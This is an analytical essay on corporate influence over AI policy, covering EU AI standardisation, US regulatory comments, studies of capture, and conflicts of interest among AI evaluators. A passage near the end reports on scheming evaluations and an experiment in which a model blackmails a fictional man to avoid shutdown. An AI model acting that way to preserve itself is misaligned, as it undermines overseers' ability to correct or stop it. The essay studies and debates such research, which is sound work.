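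National bodies normally consult the public on a finished draft, in a stage called the enquiry, and then hold a formal vote. Under the new procedure, a draft that does well in the enquiry can skip the vote. The committee would then leave comments from the enquiry for the next version of the standard. If a consumer group found a serious loophole during the enquiry but most national bodies approved the draft, the loophole could go into the published text. The Commission could still refuse to give that text legal force, so its review now matters more.

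CEN-CENELEC described the change as exceptional and temporary. It said JTC 21 had attracted the widest participation ever seen in European AI standardisation, and pointed to the group it had set up to make the work more inclusive. That group's newsletter reaches about 500 subscribers, but ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) tells readers that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers them to their national standards body for details.

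### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. Anjinho opened an inquiry in September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she questioned the Commission's statement that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. The EU's highest court had ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor the work in detail.

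The Commission answered in February 2026 that it did monitor the work. Seven of its officials were registered as observers on JTC 21, and about a dozen had reviewed all the drafts a year earlier. The reviewers found problems with the standards' scope, their level of detail and how they fitted together. The Commission will use its own staff for the final assessment of AI standards. For other products it has relied on outside consultants, including Ernst & Young, which has people on JTC 21.

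The Commission conceded little on secrecy. It said it held no documents showing the experts' employers, because the committee's platform records only which national body appointed each person. It argued that the court's ruling on public access does not cover drafts or minutes, because a draft is not yet law. It also argued that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell standards. Anyone can comment during the enquiry, and the European Parliament and member states can object to a standard once it has legal force.

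The legal argument may be right, but under it outsiders get full access only when the text is hardest to change. It is also not a reason to keep the list of members secret. The committee's code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who said what without permission, which helps people speak frankly and admit mistakes. The committee could publish a list of members and their employers without weakening that protection. Readers could then allow for the employers' interests when judging the committee's work, which nobody could do with the tobacco industry's hidden consultants.

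In April 2026, in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), Anjinho thanked the Commission for clarifying how it monitored the committee and tried to include others. She said important questions about transparency remained and asked for a meeting about whether the Commission had legal means to demand more transparency. On 27 November she asked the Commission to improve transparency in the development of AI standards, though she cannot force it to comply.

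Legislators may settle the matter first. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on standardisation, which would increase transparency and cut the average time for writing a standard from about six years to four, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026). Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an* adds that the regulation is meant to bring in more researchers, civil society groups and public authorities. The Parliament and the member states still have to agree to it. Faster drafting may conflict with wider participation, since the October 2025 shortcuts saved time by giving most members less to do.

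### Why companies need to be in the room

Corporate Europe Observatory wanted JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission's best argument against this is that it would exclude everyone who works for a company that sells AI. The committee would lose many of the people who have built and tested these systems, and companies would have to follow a standard without having had a chance to say which parts were impossible to meet.

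The Commission's checklist for standards also calls for technical knowledge, because tests should be reproducible and requirements should be clear enough to prevent arbitrary choices. A committee of lawyers and campaigners could easily write a demanding clause on bias that two laboratories would apply in opposite ways. A developer could then choose the laboratory that would pass its system.

But technical knowledge can answer only some of the committee's questions. An engineer at the company that makes the CV ranker can say whether a test can reliably distinguish 3 per cent of unstable rankings from 5 per cent, but she has no special authority on how many applicants should have to put up with an unstable ranking. The AI Act requires the remaining risk from a high-risk system to be "acceptable" without giving a number, so the committee must answer both kinds of question. Several people told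 Corporate Europe Observatory that giving it both was the real mistake, and that even a more balanced committee would be the wrong body to decide what people's rights require.

Unlike the tobacco-dominated ISO committee, JTC 21 has consumer groups, unions and Commission officials taking part, and they have won at least one major argument. Publishing participants' employers and clients would preserve the companies' expertise while letting others judge how far to trust it. It would also let researchers test directly for influence. With the comments on each draft, the commenters' employers and the committee's decisions, they could check whether the committee accepted companies' proposals more often than other people's, and then whether the accepted proposals weakened the text or corrected errors.

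### Codes, pledges and expert reports

Companies had a different kind of access to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The Commission's AI Office appointed chairs for the drafting groups, many of them academics, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Nearly 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest, and the Commission received 430 written submissions. Model developers also met the chairs in workshops without the other participants.

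Corporate Europe Observatory predicted in January 2025, after the first draft, that developers would do most of the work. That seems too strong, because a company at these workshops had to persuade a chair, whereas a company employee on JTC 21 can edit a standard. Meeting developers separately also made sense, since they might not discuss unreleased models in front of competitors and campaigners. But the other participants could not answer arguments they had not heard. Publishing notes of each workshop, with trade secrets removed, would have solved much of this.

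Signing the code is voluntary, like signing the White House Accord. This gives companies another way to influence the text, because they can refuse to sign. The drafters may weaken a clause so that a large developer will sign, even if no one has captured them, and they may be right to do so if the alternative is no commitment at all. A legislature, by contrast, can overrule a company that objects. The public can also read each amended version of California's bill on verification organisations and see how members voted. Lobbyists can still supply wording in private, but readers can see when it entered the text.

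Companies have less control over the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific evidence review that Bengio also chairs. More than 30 governments and international bodies support it and nominate members of its advisory panel. Staff from AI companies have commented on drafts, but the independent experts who write the report have full discretion over its content. A company reviewer can therefore point out an error or supply missing evidence, but can't block a conclusion. This protects the text better than JTC 21's procedure does, partly because the report has no legal force, so companies gain less from changing it. But its writers depend on published research, which companies can influence long before drafting begins.

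An expert report can also have a single author with an obvious interest. The Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, who chairs the supervisory board of the engineering company Siemens, as its special envoy for industrial AI. He is unpaid and is to write a report on AI infrastructure and the use of AI in industry by the end of March 2027 (UA.News, *EU Ombudsman investigates appointment of Siemens chair as AI envoy*). Siemens had lobbied to exempt products covered by EU machinery rules from the AI Act. Four civil society organisations, including Corporate Europe Observatory, complained, and the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, is examining whether the Commission handled the possible conflict of interest properly (European Ombudsman, *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations*, 2026).

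The Commission replied that the report will be public and open to scrutiny. That is only a partial answer, because readers who know who wrote the report can discount it accordingly but still cannot tell which recommendations a disinterested author would have made.

### What companies tell American regulators

American federal agencies generally must invite public comments on a proposed rule and consider them before issuing it. Most comments are published with the sender's name, so researchers can study them in a way they cannot study JTC 21. The theory of information capture holds that companies win by submitting more technical material than officials or rivals can handle. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested whether comments on AI fit this pattern.

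They found 40 federal requests for comment that were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response. These drew 13,698 comments. The team dropped very short submissions, most of them from individuals, and duplicates from mass campaigns, which left 2,664. They then used a language model to extract every source that a comment cited, and checked the results against 107 comments that people had annotated by hand. The model found 81 to 90 per cent of the citations.

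Companies cited less than every other group except individuals. A comment of typical length had about four citations if it came from a company, nearly seven if it came from a trade association, and more than nine if it came from a university or civil society group. The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as companies. Companies mostly cited websites.

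Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the theory of information capture. The finding is useful, but it rests on counting citations, and a company's advantage lies mainly in knowing things that others do not. If a developer tells an agency that its safeguards blocked 97 per cent of dangerous requests in internal tests, the claim may contain no citation, yet an official may find it more persuasive than ten journal articles, and nobody outside the company can check it. The team also excluded reports attached to comments as supplements, where a company might put its technical material.

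Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual companies did, and government sources more than twice as often. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies write informally and leave the legal argument to the associations that represent them. Counting companies alone therefore understates how much evidence industry submits.

Companies were no more likely than others to cite their own work. Just over half of commenters did so at least once, and 38 of them accounted for 55 per cent of the self-citations. Those 38 included 13 civil society groups, ten companies and nine universities. When companies cited their own research, 64 per cent of it had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38 per cent for universities. The team treats this difference as a lead for further work because it is based on only 117 citations by companies. Of the research papers that universities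 cited, 40 per cent were their own, compared with 16 per cent for companies, which contradicts the team's claim in their discussion that companies referred to their own research most often.

The study did not examine whether any comment changed a rule. Tran and colleagues review earlier research which found that American agencies do respond to comments and that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, influence final rules more than others do. But a study of 854 federal rules found that about two thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text, often because the agency was explaining why it had rejected a comment. An agency that expects to be sued has good reason to discuss a large company's comment at length even when it rejects the advice.

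## Interviews, news studies and career records: who counts as an independent AI expert

Companies also influence policy through private dinners, research grants and job offers, which don't appear in a federal agency's file of comments. Two studies have tried to map this wider influence, one by interviewing people who work on AI policy and the other by reading news reports. Both found many ways companies try to influence policy, but neither can show how often they succeed. The experts who judge AI companies have also become a subject of dispute. Critics have documented ties between evaluators, developers and wealthy donors. These ties are good reasons to check an evaluator's work, though most are weak evidence that the work is wrong.

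### What people in AI policy described

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews, two with current or former congressional staff, five with researchers, and ten with people at advocacy groups, think tanks and a foundation. The interviewer showed interviewees a table of ways companies might influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. Two team members then coded the transcripts separately, and their coding agreed closely.

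| Mechanism | Interviews naming it | Meaning | An example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Influencing which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | Offering a company's own safety policy as the model for regulation |
| Academic capture | 10 | Influencing what academics study or say, through money, computing power or jobs | Endowing professorships for people who share the company's views |
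| Information management | 9 | Withholding information, or releasing only what helps | OpenAI publishing less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models |
| Capture through status | 7 | Gaining influence from a reputation for technical knowledge or from social prestige | Politicians echoing executives they would like to be close to |

Interviewees also named ordinary lobbying in thirteen interviews. Because they were choosing from a list, the counts show which mechanisms they recognised, not which ones they would have thought of unprompted. But they didn't agree with everything on the list. Companies obstructing official procedures and companies overwhelming officials with information each came up in only one interview.

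A former congressional staffer said that companies can support "people who genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs" instead of paying anyone to change their mind. This is industrial selection applied to opinions, and it leaves critics no dishonest researcher to expose. An AI ethics researcher recalled asking a group of people at a conference who were very critical of corporate influence how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large share had.

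Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They mainly worried that companies would get weak rules or none at all.

### A hundred news articles

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms of capture, ranging from bribery to exaggerating what AI can do, and looked for them in 100 news articles. They took 25 articles from a collection that team members had built up while discussing the subject. The other 75 were Reuters reports from the months around three global AI summits and the EU's negotiations over the AI Act. To find these, the team started with 24,629 search results and kept Reuters articles whose titles contained words such as "policy", "Nvidia" or "Musk". They then removed irrelevant articles and sampled the 75 from the 181 that remained.

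Two people read each article and marked the mechanisms they saw. Their initial choices matched fully for 21 articles, partly for 44 and not at all for 35. They then discussed each disagreement and dropped any mechanism they could not agree on. This kind of discussion catches oversights, such as a passage one reader missed, but it is less likely to correct an assumption shared by both readers, who belonged to the same team.

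The final count was 249 instances. Most often, companies were trying to influence public debate or getting round the law. The team found companies disregarding existing laws in 17 per cent of cases and misinterpreting them in 14 per cent, where a "case" appears to mean an article. The most frequent argument against regulation, that it stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15.

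Lobbying was named as important in 13 of Wei's 17 interviews, but it appeared in 40 per cent of the articles the team collected itself and only 3 per cent of the Reuters articles. Reporters can cover a private meeting only if somebody reveals it, while executives often complain about red tape in public. Counting news reports therefore makes public argument look more important than private persuasion, whatever their real effects.

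Many of the 27 mechanisms also fall well short of capture. "Government adopting industry framing" could describe a minister who considered a rule and honestly concluded that it would do more harm than good. The list also includes funding outside research, whatever the research finds. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs or link any mechanism to a regulatory outcome. They still urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, and they may be right, but their counts can't establish that it is one.

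### Who staffs and funds the evaluators

Joe Bak-Coleman, who led the study of undeclared ties in social media research, has made the most detailed public case against evaluators' independence. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum, the group of twelve organisations behind the September letter on embedded evaluators. He argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators, and that staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. He writes that much of the money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has taken a strong interest in AI safety.

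Five days later, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, he added several cases of people or organisations with ties to the developers they assess or to those developers' rivals. The table below combines his main examples with others. Stan (2026) reports the grant to Redwood Research in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*.

| Person or organisation | Tie | Source |
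|---|---|---|
| Page Hedley, head of Guidelight, a Forum member | Former policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI; former programme director at a philanthropic fund | Guidelight's biography of him, quoted by Bak-Coleman |
| Rajiv Dattani, METR board member | Former founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator | Bak-Coleman |
| Tom Cunningham, METR | Left OpenAI, then worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI | Bak-Coleman |
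| Luke Hewitt, co-author of a Transluce report | Consulted for OpenAI and contributed to GPT-4o's system card; the Transluce report later evaluated GPT-4o | Bak-Coleman |
| Goodfire | Anthropic invested in it in April 2025; it now assesses Anthropic's rival OpenAI | Bak-Coleman |
| METR | Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them | METR |
| Redwood Research | $36 million grant from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving | Stan |

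Dattani also signed the Forum's letter as co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, according to the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Transluce states on its *Governance* page that it founded the Forum and chairs it. Transluce, an evaluator that OpenAI has admitted, therefore leads the body that defines what independence from OpenAI should mean. It knows the practical problems well but also has an interest in a definition it can meet.

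The donors' interests are less direct. Stan reports that the next wave of AI safety funding depends on AI companies listing their shares. If so, evaluators as a group will have more money when investors think highly of the companies they evaluate. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, makes a similar complaint about the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, alleging that it has close ties to donors who financed the companies it has assessed.

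Some evaluators refuse money that others would accept. METR takes no payment for risk assessments, and its fundraising page says it cannot accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. That rule would not by itself stop donations from an investor who owns Anthropic shares but does not work for a frontier AI company.

### The Forum's reply

After Bak-Coleman's first article, people involved in the Forum pointed him to AEF-1, its 19-page standard for independent evaluations. He thought it was full of loopholes. For example, one checklist question is whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the company being evaluated or its direct competitors. Someone who left the company last month, or expects to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. *PNAS*, a leading scientific journal, asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous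 48 months.

Bak-Coleman's best example is METR's assessment of Anthropic before the company listed its shares. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet METR answered no to the question about simultaneous employment. The answer was accurate, which supports his complaint about the question. But he cites METR's own disclosures, so METR did not hide the talks from readers.

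AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts of interest, which surely covers a job offer from the company under evaluation. But it relies on evaluators to recognise their own conflicts, and a specific question is harder to overlook. The Forum could easily close this gap by asking about job offers and about the previous four years.

Other gaps would remain. Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1 cannot stop the prospect of future access from influencing an evaluation. An evaluator can disclose that it hopes a developer will invite it back, but that hope could still affect its work.

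He borrows his test of independence from METR's conflict-of-interest policy. The test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have materially less trust in the assessment. He then asks readers how they would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the charity were called "Carboniferous Giving". Many people would trust such an arrangement less, but trust is a poor guide to accuracy. People trusted Robert Kehoe's lead research for decades, and tobacco companies' hidden consultants seemed independent because readers did not know who paid them.

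Bak-Coleman does not show that any of the people he names slanted a finding, and he says he is concerned with the structure, not individual conduct. He is not neutral about their work, since he dismisses as "crank claims" the idea that AI is about to destroy humanity, which some of the people he criticises take seriously. His lack of neutrality does not affect whether the job talks or the investment in Goodfire took place.

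### Bootleggers and Baptists

Other critics accuse safety campaigners of helping the largest developers, even if the campaigners take no money from those companies. The economist Bruce Yandle called this kind of alliance "bootleggers and Baptists", after the supporters of American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they gained customers when legal sellers were closed.

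The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the idea to AI. It casts safety campaigners, many of them "undoubtedly sincere", as the Baptists. Large developers are the bootleggers, who benefit because compliance costs fall more heavily on small competitors. Suppose a law required every developer to spend $2 million a year on audits. The audits would take up 0.01 per cent of revenue at a company that brings in $20 billion a year, and 20 per cent at a start-up that brings in $10 million.

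The argument depends on which companies the law covers. A law that applied only to the most powerful models would not affect the start-up. One of Wei's interviewees, an economist, thought that regulatory barriers to entry hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars. Only three of the 17 interviews discussed companies using AI policy against their competitors. One interviewee said this was not yet a goal because developers had not successfully commercialized their products.

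That last reason held in early 2024 but no longer does. By December 2026 Anthropic had listed its shares, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had called for structured constraints on the most advanced models (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Recommend Structured Constraints On Frontier AI Models*). Both companies now have much more to gain from keeping competitors out.

Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a partisan opinion article, makes a harsher version of the charge. It claims that the regulation Amodei wants would rely on institutions that Anthropic, its investors and people close to him directly control. The documented ties do not support this, because a grant from an organisation whose donors are enthusiastic about AI does not amount to control by Anthropic.

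One of Amodei's proposals is to limit how fast AI systems improve themselves. A limit on every company would favor whichever was ahead when it took effect, so it is reasonable to ask whether Anthropic expects to benefit. But Amodei also said that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, which it would have little reason to do if it only wanted to slow its rivals.

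The R Street Institute would prefer private organisations to compete at writing and enforcing rules for AI. It argues that a careless provider would lose credibility and money, and cites insurers and credit-rating agencies as examples of such services. The rating agencies are a bad precedent, because competition for the banks' business was one reason they gave generous ratings before 2008. The proposal would also suit any developer that wanted to avoid government audits. The "Baptists and bootleggers" account could therefore apply to opponents of regulation too, with sincere believers in free markets as the Baptists and these developers as the bootleggers.

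Yandle's theory explains how people with different motives can support the same law, but it can't be used to tell a good law from a bad one. A law against selling contaminated milk may also help large dairies. To judge an AI audit requirement, one would have to compare what it costs new companies with the harm it prevents.

### Sceptics and academics face similar charges

People who warn about regulatory capture can also be serving a company's interests. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of capture accusations that seem to serve the accuser, including statements by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. In 2023 Andreessen Horowitz announced it would fund political candidates who opposed "misguided regulatory policy". LeCun's employer also had a stake in the argument, but he later accused Meta of fudging its benchmark results,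 which suggests he was not simply speaking for the company.

Two of Wei's interviewees independently raised the case of Cédric O, a former French digital minister known for criticising the technology industry. After joining the French developer Mistral, he lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company. His new position might have changed his mind, or Mistral might have wanted him because he already agreed with it. Either way, people who remembered him as a critic of the industry needed to know about his tie to Mistral.

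A dispute over scheming evaluations shows that knowing a critic's employer settles little. These evaluations test for signs that a model is secretly working against the people in charge of it. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute said in a report that many of them relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and drew exaggerated conclusions. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, David Sacks, then Donald Trump's AI czar, said that the tests used a flawed method "effectively designed to grab headlines". Séb Krier of Google DeepMind said that most papers on scheming lacked basic scientific rigour.

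Krier works for a company that builds the kind of model these tests examine, and Sacks belonged to an administration that was sceptical of AI regulation. But the British institute, which studies these dangers itself, had made many of the same criticisms. Its scientists wanted better tests because they took the risk seriously, and they noted that some studies already met a high standard, including one led by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. The institute's report therefore gave good support to Sacks's claim about method, but what he said about the researchers' purpose went beyond it.

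One well-known experiment partly fits his description. Researchers at Anthropic created a situation in which a model could blackmail a fictional man who planned to shut it down. Aengus Lynch, who led the work, said they had closed off the model's other options one by one and aimed for a demonstration "as shockingly harmful as possible". The experiment shows what a model can do under pressure, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use. His colleague Evan Hubinger argued that the team had made it very clear that the conditions were artificial, and that researchers were not necessarily to blame when others misinterpreted their results.

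Academics are more often accused of not understanding the technology. One of Wei's interviewees said that executives who opposed regulation called experts outside the industry "old" and claimed that anyone who really built AI systems would not be afraid of them. This argument lets companies decide who counts as an expert, since most of the people who build the largest systems work for them. The executives' claim is also contradicted by the fact that many of the people most worried about AI have worked at developers. Jefferson Public Radio reports that a former OpenAI whistleblower signed the letter on embedded evaluators.

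Journalists can reinforce the companies' claim to expertise without meaning to. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of *New York Times* coverage of AI, which found that 67 per cent of quotations came from technology companies and 6 per cent from civil society. The newspaper tended to describe people from industry as experts and people from civil society as sceptics. Readers could easily conclude that only the people from industry knew the subject.

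Evaluators may also receive more authority than they want. After METR tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude, some people took it for an auditor. METR replied in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had run only informal pilots and should not be considered to have audited either model. Otherwise, a developer could have benefited from METR's reputation without passing an audit.

### From a tie to a biased finding

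Suppose one in ten favourable reports by evaluators without industry ties leaves out a serious problem, compared with two in ten by evaluators with ties. Ties would double the risk of a misleading report, which is a strong reason to check reports by evaluators with ties more carefully. But eight in ten of those reports would still be sound, and a regulator that discarded them all would lose much more good evidence than bad.

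The regulator would also struggle to replace them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have turned to a handful of small evaluation groups, mostly non-profits. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) warned that outside evaluators already had too little access and that tighter security would make this worse. People who understand how developers train and monitor their largest models have mostly learned it by working for a developer. Excluding everyone with a past tie could leave the regulator with an independent team that does not know which records to ask for.

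Industry experts can be useful and self-interested in the same conversation. The former congressional staffer whom Wei interviewed remembered a hearing with former senior officials who had gone to work for a cryptocurrency exchange. They gave Congress real help on preventing cybercrime, along with points that served their employer. Congress would have lost that help by excluding them, but it needed someone else in the room who could tell the useful advice from the self-interested points.

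According to Bak-Coleman, when American heart associations write medical guidelines, a panellist with a tie to a company may join the discussion but may not vote on recommendations that affect that company's products or competing ones. This is a sensible compromise that an AI evaluation team could adapt. A former OpenAI engineer could explain how OpenAI's monitoring works, while colleagues without such ties decide whether it is good enough. This is harder in a team of six than in a large medical association, but if everyone on the team had a tie, an outside reviewer could make the final judgement.

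### Which ties matter most

A pending job offer is probably the most serious tie in Bak-Coleman's examples. The evaluator could gain a large salary and shares from the company she is judging, and she knows without being threatened that it could withdraw the offer if it disliked her report. If she were removed from the evaluation, the team would lose one person for a few months, so there is little excuse for keeping her on it.

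Current business with the company matters almost as much. The Forum's letter says that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies. Faculty, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, seems to fail this condition because its parent company, Accenture, has a large partnership with Anthropic. Goodfire's case is less clear. If Anthropic still owns part of Goodfire, Goodfire might be too harsh on OpenAI, or it might try to please OpenAI as a possible customer. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but would still allow it to do the assessment.

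Influence through a donor requires more steps. Suppose a philanthropist owns $2 billion of shares in a developer and gives an evaluator $20 million a year. A damaging report that lowered the share price by 1 per cent would cost him $20 million, as much as the yearly grant, so his financial interest is not trivial. But for that interest to affect the evaluator's report, he would have to care more about the shares than about the work he is funding, and the evaluator would have to know or guess this and change its report. Long grants that the donor cannot cancel would make this much less likely, as would money from several donors with different investments.

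Bak-Coleman expects people to reply that some donors have moved their AI shares into charitable vehicles. This is a partial answer, because the donors no longer profit personally. But if the charity keeps the shares, it will have less to give away when their price falls.

Donors probably have more influence over what evaluators study than over what they conclude. A philanthropist who worries mainly about AI helping terrorists will fund tests for that, and researchers who want to study AI in policing or surveillance may find it harder to get a grant. One danger can end up with ten careful studies and another with none, even if nobody suppresses any research. This funding could help developers by drawing attention away from harms their products already cause, but it also pays for the research most likely to justify delaying a new model.

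Past employment is a weaker sign of bias unless it was recent or the person still owns shares. Someone who used to work for OpenAI might trust former colleagues too much or too little, depending on whether they left on good terms or in anger. Readers should be able to find out easily that Cunningham and Hewitt once worked for OpenAI, but they cannot tell from this alone in which direction to adjust for bias. Past employment matters more if a former employee is judging something she helped to build, because she would be assessing her own decisions.

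Evaluators can have a similar attachment to their ideas. METR says it prototyped a way for developers to strengthen their safeguards as their models become more capable, and that many developers have since adopted policies built on it. METR knows these policies very well, but it would have to admit its own mistake if the whole approach turned out to be wrong. A register of financial interests would not record this attachment, so at least some reviewers of such policies should be sceptical of the idea behind them.

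Some commercial ties could favour alarming findings. Apollo Research calls for more access and resources in its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It also offers a monitoring product, Watcher, which might attract more customers if companies worried about models misbehaving. Its staff may never think about this when they write a report. But anyone who discounts every reassuring finding from an evaluator with ties to a developer should be equally cautious about alarming findings from people who sell protection against misbehaving models.
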